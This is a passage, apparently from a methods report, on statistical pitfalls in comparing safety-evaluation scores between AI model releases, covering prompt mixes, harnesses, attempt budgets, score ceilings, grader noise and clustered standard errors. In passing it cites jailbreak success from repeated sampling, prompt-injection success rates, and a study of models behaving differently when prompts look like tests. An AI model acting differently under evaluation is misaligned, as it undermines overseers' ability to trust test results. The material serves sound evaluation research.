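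Smaller changes to prompt sets are routine. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* describes adding policy areas and refreshing a small subset of prompts after Claude Opus 4. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added a few problems to CoBench, its test of diagnosing real engineering failures. It warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those in an earlier report, though it thought the effect on scores was small. New prompts that barely change the average score could still substantially change the relation between scores and outcomes if the grader handles that type of prompt badly.

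### Changed harnesses

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools, runs the test and enforces limits. Changing the harness can change both the model's answers and their scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a major upgrade of the tools, environments and token limits in February 2026. Scores rose significantly afterward. Epoch re-ran key models, and its graph shows only results from the new version by default.

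The choice of test items mattered much less here. Epoch uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 coding issues, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Dropping the 16 issues Epoch excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The harness sometimes changes which model produces the answer. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI used two older models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as fallbacks for tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 refused. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks used a fallback. The score was 22.90% with these tasks included and 10.69% when Vals AI counted them as failures. In a pooled sample, the release marker would be wrong for most of the SRE Bench rows, because an older release helped to produce the output. A team should record which model wrote each answer and analyse the refusals separately.

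### More attempts per prompt

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a test that allows more attempts will find more harmful answers. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 for two jailbreak methods. The study's researchers selected the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each prompt for the first method, but generated only one answer per prompt for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that with a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts succeed at least once 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is more effective.

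Chouldechova and colleagues asked two Llama 2 models 100 harmful questions and collected 49 answers per question under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate per answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). But the share of questions with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more questions had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

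A team can't convert a harmful-answer rate from one number of attempts per prompt to another using only the average rate. Suppose release A always gives a harmful answer to 20% of prompts and never to the rest, while release B gives one 20% of the time on every prompt. Both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. With 50 attempts per prompt, release A still gives harmful answers to only 20% of prompts, but release B gives at least one to almost every prompt.

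Repeated sampling can succeed almost as often as a sophisticated attack. On another set of 160 prompts, asking Llama 2 7B the unaltered question 50 times at a high temperature gave a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the earlier study that used these prompts had a rate of 0.88, though that study used a somewhat different judge.

The number of attempts also affects how likely a flagged prompt is to have produced a harmful answer. Suppose the grader mistakenly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently. If the team takes the highest score from ten harmless answers, the chance of a false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A calibration from single answers would therefore greatly overestimate the harm among flagged prompts in a ten-attempt test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card notes a related problem, that with a large attack budget both the model and the grader must withstand every attempt.

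Reporting results at several fixed attempt budgets avoids the confusion. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' security, estimated for OpenAI how often prompt injections succeed within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. With 15 attempts per scenario, the rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates use the same 1,810 attacks and the same budget, so neither the attacks nor the budget can explain the difference.

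### Labels for only some scores

Teams often collect expert labels only where the score suggests a problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and software engineers reviewed only those. They found 249 broken, so 87% of the filter's flags were correct.

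The audit provides no human labels for the 445 unflagged tasks. The engineers' total is 34.1% of the benchmark, but this counts every unflagged task as sound. If 5% of those tasks were broken, the true figure would be about 37%.

The same limitation applies when experts see only a model's flagged answers, as when METR's maintainers reviewed only patches that passed the tests. The team can compare the predictive value of a flag between releases, but it can't estimate a slope because it has no labels for unflagged answers (S = 0). If release B's unflagged answers became more harmful, the test would not detect the change.

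Reviewers can choose by score which answers the experts label without biasing the relation. If they instead choose answers that look unusually dangerous, the labelled answers will be more harmful than others with the same score, and a change in this practice between releases can look like a break in the relation. It is better to label a random fraction of the answers at every score and to record each fraction.

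### Anchor prompts and crossed designs

The most direct solution is to run a fixed set of *anchor prompts* on every release, with the same harness, number of attempts and grader. Experts then label a random sample of each release's answers. A difference between releases on these prompts can't come from a change in the prompt mix.

Drawing the anchor prompts from ordinary use avoids selecting them for an older model's failures. OpenAI did something similar when it simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On a matched set of tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this result only compares scores. Testing whether the relation between scores and outcomes has changed would also require independently checking a sample of flagged and unflagged tasks from both models.

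Anchor prompts cover only the kinds of request that someone thought to include. They can also become saturated or leak into training data, so a team eventually needs new ones. It should run both the old and the new prompts on both releases. If 65% of flagged answers to the old prompts are harmful for each release, and 35% of flagged answers to the new prompts are harmful for each release, the prompts explain the whole change. If the releases differ only on the new prompts, the team may have selected those prompts based on how the old release answered them, or the new prompts may test a weakness that the old ones didn't cover.

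The regression includes a marker N for the new prompt set and the product S × N. The coefficients c and d then compare releases on the same prompt set. Adding the terms D × N and S × D × N tests whether the difference between releases depends on the prompt set.

OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests by the time it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card in September 2026, so it reported Astra's results on the new versions as well as the old ones.

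Crossing prompt sets with releases is possible only while the old release is available. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) tried to recreate TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose creators had used a version of GPT-3 to discard questions that it answered correctly. That version was no longer available, so the study recreated only the part of the test that hadn't been filtered. A release can also change under the same name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it originally tested.

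A team can generate new adversarial prompts against models that aren't part of the comparison. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) generated its questions against five smaller models that it left out of its final evaluation. This prevents direct selection against either release, but a smaller model from the same developer may share one release's weaknesses. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, shows how to check for this. It kept harmful questions only if at least two of five model families refused them, then compared the versions used as filters with other versions from the same families, because an advantage for the filtering versions would have suggested bias.

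A team can't fix the prompts in advance when attackers adapt, but it can fix the attackers' effort. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) used three attacker models with six starting seeds each for every combination of task, target and defence. It then tried the best attack from each of the 18 runs on 60 further items. The attacks can still differ when effort is equal, so the team should record the type of each one.

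### Reweighting and overlap

If the team has already collected samples with different mixes, it can reweight one to match the other. In the false-break example, release B's 200 flagged answers include 50 about hacking (40 harmful) and 150 stories (30 harmful). To match release A's mix, each hacking answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3 and each story a weight of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The weighted harmful share is then (3 × 40 + 30/3)/200 = 65%, the same as for release A.

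Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 50 hacking answers carry three quarters of the weight. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for release A, and the 200 labels give about the same precision as 86 labels from a sample that already had the right mix.

The right weights depend on the question. Matching the mix of types among answers with the same score, as here, tests the relation within types. Matching the mix of prompts also counts any change caused by the new release refusing some types more often. When the relation has changed in only some types, the size of the measured change also depends on the target mix. In the hidden-break example, the harmful share of flagged answers falls by 30 points if hacking makes up 75% of them, but by only 10 points if it makes up 25%. A team that wants to know about ordinary use should weight by the mix in real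 traffic, which the difficult prompts in system cards don't represent.

Stratifying and reweighting both depend on sorting prompts into the right types. The team should define the types from the prompts, not the answers, because answers can change with a new release. The types may also miss an important distinction. For example, when Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag attacks with 20 topics, "other" was a common choice.

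Before using either method, the team should count the labelled answers for each combination of release, type and score. If only 5 of release B's 200 flagged answers concerned hacking, each of those 5 would need a weight of 30, and one unusual answer could change the conclusion. If none did, weighting would not help, and the team could compare the releases only on fiction.

To look for differences that the types don't capture, the team can train a classifier to predict which release's batch a prompt came from, using only the prompt, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the batches differ. Reading the prompts it classifies most confidently often shows how they differ, and may suggest a type to add. This result doesn't prove that the difference affects the relation between scores and outcomes, since the classifier may have learned something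 harmless, such as a new date format.

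## False breaks from curved relations, score ceilings and noisy scores

The score scale can produce a false break even if both releases answer the same prompts. The pooled regression assumes that the relation is a straight line and that scores contain no error. If either assumption fails and the releases have different average scores, the release terms can be significant even though the same underlying relation holds for both.

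### One curve and two straight lines

Suppose that in both releases the harmful share of answers rated S is S²/100, so the share rises faster at higher ratings. Release A's answers get ratings of 1, 3 and 5 equally often, and release B's get 5, 7 and 9. Experts label 100 answers at each rating, 300 per release, and the harmful shares in their labels match the true shares. Fitting a line to each release's labels by least squares then gives −0.06 + 0.06S for release A and −0.46 + 0.14S for release B.

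| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harmful share, both releases | 1% | 9% | 25% | 49% | 81% |
| Release A's line | 0% | 12% | 24% | 36% | 48% |
| Release B's line | −32% | −4% | 24% | 52% | 80% |

The interaction coefficient is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.018, so the test rejects equal slopes. More labels make the problem worse, as they do with a changed prompt mix.

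Checking each release separately does little to reveal a curved relation. In release A, a straight line through the harmful shares for answers rated 1 and 5 would give 13% at a score of 3, but the actual share is 9%. The gap of 4 percentage points has a standard error of 3.6 points, so release A's data look compatible with a straight line. The same is true of release B.

On the statistics blog Data Colada, Simonsohn explains this as a case of omitted variables. The regression leaves out S², and because release B has the higher scores, S × D is correlated with S² and picks up its effect. In Simonsohn's example, the outcome is x² plus noise, and a second variable z has no effect but has a correlation of 0.5 with x. A linear regression still finds an interaction between x and z. According to Simonsohn's paper *Interacting With Curves*, the false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations.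 Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) show that the problem also occurs with other curves and with nonlinear dependence between the variables.

The simplest fix is to add S² to the regression. In the example, c and d then become zero, but the standard error of d rises from 0.018 to about 0.074 because, with these data, a bend in one shared curve is barely distinguishable from a difference between two lines. A team that doesn't know the shape of the curve can use a *generalised additive model*, which estimates a smooth curve from the data and is Simonsohn's preferred method. It can also use *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. That restriction is reasonable for most graders and keeps the fit from following every bump in a small sample.

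Logistic regression helps only if the true curve is close to logistic. In this example the log-odds slopes are 0.74 for release A and 0.63 for release B. This difference is small for the sample size and has the opposite sign to the difference in the linear model.

### Comparing releases where their scores overlap

A flexible curve can't compensate for missing data. In the example, release A has answers rated 1, 3 and 5, and release B has answers rated 5, 7 and 9, so the releases overlap only at 5. At that score the harmful shares are equal, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points on the difference. Comparing the releases at any other score requires extending at least one release's curve into a range where that release has no answers.

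Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu call this a lack of common support in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models* (2019) and warn that it can make estimates misleading. Scores need to overlap between releases, just as prompt types do. A team should plot both score distributions first and restrict its conclusions to the shared range. It can also send more answers from that range to the experts.

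Comparing answers with exactly the same score also prevents curvature from causing a false break. If the team replaced S with S² as its score, both releases in the example would lie on one straight line and the interaction would vanish. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* calls such interactions removable, because they appear or disappear with the choice of scale. Changing the scale this way can't change the gap between two releases at the same score, and the shuffling test described for rare outcomes uses only these gaps.

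Grouping scores into bands is less safe. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest splitting the moderating variable into low, medium and high bins and estimating the effect in each, which here means estimating the release gap separately for low, medium and high scores. But the relation can still curve within a wide bin. Simonsohn simulated 300 scenarios with curved effects and no interaction, and in several of them binning produced a false interaction more than 70% of the time.

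Hainmueller, Mummolo, Xu and two coauthors replied in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025) that the critique doesn't clearly define the causal effect, and that it fails once the effect is defined. This dispute matters less for evaluators, who are asking whether E[Y | S] is the same in both releases. It is the same in the example, so a significant interaction is a false alarm regardless of the causal question.

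### Scores near the maximum

When a new release does so well that most of its outputs get the top score, there is little variation left from which to estimate a slope. The standard error of a slope is approximately

σ / (SD of the scores × √n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n the number of labels. Suppose a judge rates code patches from 0 to 10, and the outcome is whether a maintainer accepts the patch. With σ = 0.4 and 200 labels, a release whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 gives a standard error of 0.014. If 90% of the next release's patches get a 10 and the rest get a 9, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.094.

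If the true slope is 0.05 for both releases, a typical 95% interval for the new one would run from −0.13 to 0.23. The team might conclude that the score no longer predicts acceptance, when the interval is too wide to tell. The team would need about 8,900 labels to estimate the new slope as precisely as the old one. Slope estimates are also imprecise when a release is nearly always harmless, so its scores sit at the bottom of a harm scale, or when a grader gives nearly every output the same score.

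A ceiling can also create a false break. The judge gives a 10 to every patch above some level of quality, so the 10s from a better release may be better patches than the 10s from its predecessor. Suppose that on a scale without an upper limit, the patches rated 10 would average 11 for the old release and 13 for the new one, and that each point adds 5 percentage points to the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate for top-rated patches would then be 10 percentage points higher for the new release. The old calibration would underestimate the new release, but only because the scale stops at 10. More labels can't fix this. The team needs a finer scale or harder tasks, applied to both releases.

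*Item response theory* is one way to get more information from a test that is close to its ceiling. It models the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly as

logistic[a(θ − b)],

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this to the results of 102 language models, and then gave each new model the questions that were most informative at its estimated level. They measured saturation by how steadily scores rose during training. With ten questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and score was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an existing method that also used ten. But the result is one ability estimate per model. It can improve a comparison of average performance, but it can't replace a score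 for each output in the pooled regression.

### How noise flattens a slope

Graders are also inconsistent. If an LLM judge rates the same answer 4 on one run and 6 on the next, part of each rating is noise. Write the observed score as

S = T + E,

where T is the *true score*, the average rating over many runs, and E is random error. *Reliability* is the share of the variance of S that comes from T.

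Suppose the outcome is the experts' severity grade, and each point of true score adds 0.10 to it. The least-squares slope is the covariance of score and outcome divided by the variance of the score. Random error adds nothing to the covariance but increases the variance, so

observed slope = true slope × Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)] = true slope × reliability.

Suppose the error variance is 1 for both releases. If release A's true scores have a variance of 4, reliability is 4/5 and the observed slope is 0.08. If release B's answers are more alike, with a true-score variance of 1, reliability is 1/2 and the observed slope is 0.05. The slope falls by more than a third even though the judge is equally noisy for both releases and a one-point difference in true score corresponds to the same difference in outcome. With 1,000 graded answers per release and the same scatter as in the earlier severity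 example, the difference in slopes would be about three standard errors.

Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, derive a more general version that adds a term for omitted variables, meaning anything else that affects the outcome and correlates with the true score. A change in either reliability or the omitted variables can therefore change the observed slope.

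Such a break is false only as evidence that the underlying scores have become less informative about harm. The change is real for a team that predicts harm from single ratings, because its predictions for release B will be worse if it keeps using the old line.

### How noise creates a false intercept difference

Noise can also shift the whole line when the releases have the same reliability but different average scores. An answer with an unusually high rating probably got there partly by luck, so its true score is likely to be closer to its release's average. If μ is the average score and the true scores and errors are normally distributed, the expected true score is

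μ + reliability × (S − μ).

Let reliability be 0.8, and let the average score be 3 for release A and 6 for release B. An answer rated 5 then has an expected true score of 4.6 if it comes from release A and 5.2 if it comes from release B. At 0.10 per point, release B's answer will be 0.06 more severe on average, and the same gap appears at every rating. In general the gap is

true slope × (1 − reliability) × difference in average scores.

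With a reliability of 0.5 it would be 0.15. The release with the lower average harm rating will therefore also look safer at any given rating, so a team could count the same improvement twice.

### The history of this test in education and employment

Psychologists have used the same regression for decades to ask whether a test predicts equally well for different groups of people. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased against a group if its predictions for members of that group are consistently too low, and biased in the group's favour if they are consistently too high. Cleary compared how well the SAT, an American admissions test, predicted the grades of Black and white students at three colleges. The regression lines differed significantly at only one college, where the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they got. The method became standard and is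 named after the journal version, Cleary (1968).

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, describe the consensus that followed. Researchers rarely found different slopes, and when they found different intercepts, the common line usually overpredicted the performance of minority groups. Aguinis and colleagues suspected that noise and low power could produce this pattern, so they simulated 3,185,000 combinations of conditions with 5,000 samples each. Total sample sizes ran from 100 to 1,000, reliabilities ran from 0.70 to 1, and group averages differed by zero to one standard deviation. They also varied the minority group's share of the sample, the size of the true difference between the lines, and *range restriction*, where the sample includes only people who scored above a cut-off.

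When the slopes really differed, the test detected the difference only 56% of the time on average. The true difference explained an average of 6.8% of the variance in performance, but the difference measured in the samples explained only 1.1%. Under conditions typical of many hiring studies, with 300 or 400 people and a true difference that explained 1% of the variance, power was about 9%.

The intercept test, by contrast, raised false alarms too often: 9% of the time instead of 5% when there was no true difference of either kind. Aguinis and colleagues calculated a realistic case with a reliability of 0.80, groups one standard deviation apart and 20% of people in the minority group. The false-alarm rate was 11.7% with 250 people and 45.8% with 1,500.

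False alarms were even more common when the slopes differed and the sample included only high scorers, reaching 82% in one setting with 1,000 people. The intercept test assumes parallel lines, and over a narrow range of scores, two lines with different slopes can look parallel with a gap between them. An evaluator whose experts label only high-scoring answers has the same problem.

The averages depend on which conditions the simulation included, so they don't estimate how often real studies go wrong. The slope test's false-alarm rate also stayed near 5% throughout, but this is limited reassurance for model releases because the simulation gave both groups the same spread of true scores and the same reliability, so the false slope difference described above could not arise.

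Real data have supported part of the argument. Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, replied with data on more than 475,000 students. After corrections, slope differences explained between 0.1% and 1.3% of the variance in first-year grades, and intercept differences explained between 0.4% and 3.2%. Grades were still lower than predicted for Black and Hispanic students. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, avoided the flawed intercept test and still found that ability tests usually overpredict Black employees' job performance. Noise can create a false intercept difference, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference found in these studies.

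The evidence on slopes is less settled. Aguinis and Culpepper reanalysed Mattern and Patterson's data with a measure of fit that penalises extra coefficients. The model that let both slopes and intercepts differ between groups fitted best in all 247 samples comparing Black and white students, and in all 264 comparing Latinx and white students. This uniformity is surprising because the Black and white samples contained only about 120 Black students each on average. If the slope differences were as small as Mattern and Patterson's lowest estimates, a simpler model should have fitted best in some of those samples by chance.

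### Repeated scoring and its cost

The most direct repair for noisy scores is to grade every answer several times and average the ratings. With k independent ratings, the error variance falls from 1 to 1/k. In the example with a true slope of 0.10, this gives:

| Ratings per answer | Reliability, A | Reliability, B | Observed slope, A | Observed slope, B | False difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
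| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.007 |

Ten ratings cost ten times as much as one, but automatic ratings are usually much cheaper than expert labels, so the extra ratings are often worth the money.

Alternatively, the team can rate each answer twice and correct the slopes. If the errors on the two runs are independent, the correlation between the ratings within a release estimates the reliability of a single rating. Dividing each single-rating slope by its release's reliability gives 0.08/0.80 = 0.10 and 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, and the false break disappears. The correction also divides the standard errors by these reliabilities. With 1,000 graded answers per release, the standard error of the difference in slopes rises from about 0.009 to 0.017, before counting uncertainty in the reliabilities. The team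 also needs to estimate reliability separately for each release, because applying release A's 0.80 to both would leave slopes of 0.10 and 0.06.

Neither repair removes errors that the judge repeats. If it overrates long answers on every run, the ratings will agree with each other and still be wrong. A judge set to always give the same rating to the same answer would appear perfectly reliable. Using several different judges or differently worded grading instructions exposes more of this error, though judges can share a bias. A team that will act on single ratings should report the uncorrected relation, since its decisions depend on that relation.

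### Differential item functioning

Test designers ask a similar question about individual test questions, or items. An item shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The logistic regression with a release marker would test for this if a correct answer replaced the outcome, ability replaced the score, and group replaced the release. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, applied the idea to translated benchmarks, including one that 102 language models took in 11 languages. Some languages are harder overall, so they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than the anchors implied, and traced the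 instability in difficulty to specific items rather than whole languages. Two releases are harder to compare because each is a single test-taker and the method needs many per group. But a team can still check whether a change in the pass rate comes from a few items, and read those items before deciding that the meaning of the whole score has changed.

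## Dependent observations, sample size and non-significant results

The tests so far treat labelled answers as independent. Often they aren't, because evaluators take several answers to each prompt, write many prompts from one template, rely on a few experts for all the labels, or run the same prompts on every release. Answers that share a prompt, template or expert tend to have similar errors. Ignoring this usually makes standard errors too small, but it can make them too large when releases share prompts.

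### The design effect

Suppose a team labels m answers to each prompt, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two answers to the same prompt. Compared with independent answers, the variance of the average outcome is larger by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 prompts, ten answers to each and ρ = 0.5, the variance is inflated by a factor of 5.5. The 200 labels carry as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.3 times what the ordinary formula gives.

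Answers to different prompts from one template can be nearly as similar as repeated answers to the same prompt. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. For the small model tested, ρ was about 0.74. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, 95% intervals calculated without accounting for the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Increasing the number of variants per template from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

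Even a tiny ρ matters if the groups are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro into its 14 subjects. For one pair of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, the score differences within a subject had a correlation of 0.036. With about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5, and the number of questions needed to detect the gap reliably rose from 432 to 13,621.

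That correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects. A team that is interested only in these 14 subjects, in fixed proportions, should treat subject as a prompt type. The choice makes a large difference. On another maths benchmark, Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between samples, and 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

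For a slope, the design effect is approximately 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per prompt and r is the correlation between scores on the same prompt multiplied by the correlation between their errors. If these correlations are 0.6 and 0.5, then r = 0.3, and the design effect with ten answers per prompt is 3.7. Dependence increases the variance of a slope less than that of an average because answers to the same prompt can have different scores, and comparing them provides information about the slope.

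### Clustered standard errors and resampling by prompt

*Clustered* standard errors allow for dependence within groups without requiring the team to estimate ρ. Social scientists developed them, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended them for language model evaluations. For one release's slope, the robust variance formula changes in one place:

Σ_g [Σ_{i in g} (S_i − S̄) e_i]² / [Σ (S_i − S̄)²]².

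This formula adds the products of score and residual within each group g and then squares the total, whereas the earlier one squared each row's product before adding. If a prompt misleads the grader in the same way every time, the products for that prompt tend to have the same sign, and the squared total is large.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for the average scores of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains each question in ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

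| | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

A team should group rows by the broadest source they share. The 250 templates in GSM-Symbolic come from only 100 original questions, so the groups should be the original questions. If both releases answered the same prompts, each group must contain the answers from both.

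The bootstrap version draws whole prompts with replacement, keeps all their answers, scores and labels, and refits the interaction regression. The standard deviation of d over a few thousand repetitions estimates its standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, resamples whole groups in this way. A third option is a mixed model with a random effect for each prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that paired tests are special cases of such a model, and that clustered estimators are too under an additional assumption.

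### Too few templates or experts

All of these methods use the groups in the sample to estimate how much groups vary, so they need a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's experiments, a bootstrap over templates gave 95% intervals that covered the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With coding tasks from two software repositories, coverage was 53%, and with a single repository it was zero, because there was nothing to resample. A team with only four or five releases has the same problem if it treats the releases as a sample.

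Qiu estimates ρ from other data and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt accuracy, even with very few sources, but coverage fell as low as 76% for the chance of success within 16 attempts. Evaluators can often estimate ρ from existing results on earlier releases, but the right value depends on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ for repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most submissions.

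*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a method similar to the pooled regression. It fits a logistic model to 1,680 answers from two versions of one model, with an interaction between the version and whether the prompt looks like a test. Clustering by item gives p-values of 0.025 for harm and 0.050 for refusals. Because there are only 20 items, the paper relies mainly on a paired rank test. The plan is to make the clustered regression the primary analysis only when there are at least 480 items.

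Answers labelled by the same expert are also dependent. Suppose experts differ in strictness, so that the share of answers each would call harmful has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If four experts label release A and four others label release B, differences in strictness alone give the estimated difference between the releases a standard error of 0.05 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 3.5 points, however many answers the experts label. If each expert instead labels a random mix of answers, half from each release, without knowing which release an answer came from, their general strictness cancels out of the difference. Including an indicator for each expert in the regression then also removes the effect of strictness on the noise.

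Automatic graders add the same kind of uncertainty when the team wants its conclusion to hold beyond one grader and one prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors in safety and ideology applications were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt. More data made the confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around an estimate that depended on those choices.

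### The same prompts on both releases

Reusing prompts across releases often gives a more precise comparison than using new ones, because much of the noise from the choice of prompts cancels when the team subtracts one release's scores from the other's. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing the two averages.

Across 40 comparisons of open models, Kotawala later found that Miller's formula for unpaired samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers reduces this gap to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to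 between 2 and 4.

These figures are for average scores. With one answer per prompt, pairing reduces the variance of the slope difference d by a fraction equal to the correlation between the two releases' scores times the correlation between their errors. If these correlations are 0.5 and 0.4, the variance falls by 20%. The variance of the gap at the average score falls by 40%, because that reduction depends only on the correlation between the errors. Pairing therefore helps more in testing the gap than in testing the slope difference.

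The ordinary regression does not account for this gain because it treats the two releases' answers as independent. Clustering by prompt does, as does a bootstrap that keeps matched answers together. Fiedler also recommends such a bootstrap for comparing corrected judge scores.

### Large item changes behind small average gains

Two releases with similar average scores may do well on different prompts, which makes pairing less useful. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of small models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, collecting ten answers per question from each model. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Qwen 3 did reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, a net gain of only 52 questions. On half of these 560 questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at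 least nine.

The averages also hid differences between subjects. Llama 3.1 did better than its predecessor in economics, law and psychology but worse in physics, while Qwen 3 did worse in law but better in economics, psychology and physics.

Some of the individual changes are probably noise. Cacioli used one threshold for all the questions in each pair of versions, and a shift of two answers out of ten was enough to exceed it. If a release has an even chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten answers from it will differ by at least two about half the time. The threshold was this low because it was based on the average noise across questions, and more than half of the questions were always right or always wrong in both versions. Noise can't explain many shifts of nine answers out of ten, so most of the Qwen changes are probably real. The Llama evidence is weaker, partly because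 the paper reports 426 changed questions in the full set but 591 in a subset of it.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that no more Qwen questions got worse than chance would produce. The shuffling appears to test whether changes in one direction were more common, not whether the questions changed at all, because the cut-off of 299 is almost exactly what coin flips would give for the direction of 560 changes. The result therefore doesn't show that the declines were noise.

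A more direct check is to compare two sets of answers from the same release. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Each of 40 model configurations answered the self-interest questions twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for two configurations, the number expected by chance.

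A single answer per question is a poor way to tell which questions changed. In the Llama pair, single answers at temperature zero missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes they showed were not reliable. Cacioli measured only correctness and so did not test whether the relation between scores and outcomes changed. But the study shows that a team should estimate the correlation between releases before counting on a large gain from pairing.

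### How many labels a slope test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors, s the standard deviation of the scores, and n the number of labelled outputs per release. If the outputs are independent, each slope has variance σ²/(n s²), so the difference d has standard error

√[2σ²/(n s²)].

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when d is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect a true change of δ 80% of the time, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

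n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / (δ² s²).

For a yes-or-no outcome with a harmful share near 30%, σ is about 0.45. If the team standardises the score so that s = 1, a slope change of 0.10 means that the difference in harmful share associated with one standard deviation of score has changed by 10 percentage points. Detecting this change requires about 318 labels per release. Detecting a change of 0.05 requires about 1,270, because halving the change quadruples the required sample. In the running example, where the slope fell from 0.05 to 0.03 per point of score, the formula gives about 600 labels per release.

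Miller derives the corresponding formula for average scores and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions. The worked example behind that advice gives 969 questions, but it uses a variance of 1/9. Its assumptions imply a variance of 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough.

For dependent answers, the team multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)r_within − m × r_between,

where r_within is the product of the score and error correlations for two answers from the same release to the same prompt. r_between is the same product for answers from different releases, and is zero if the releases have different prompts. With r_within = 0.3 and r_between = 0.2, the requirements are:

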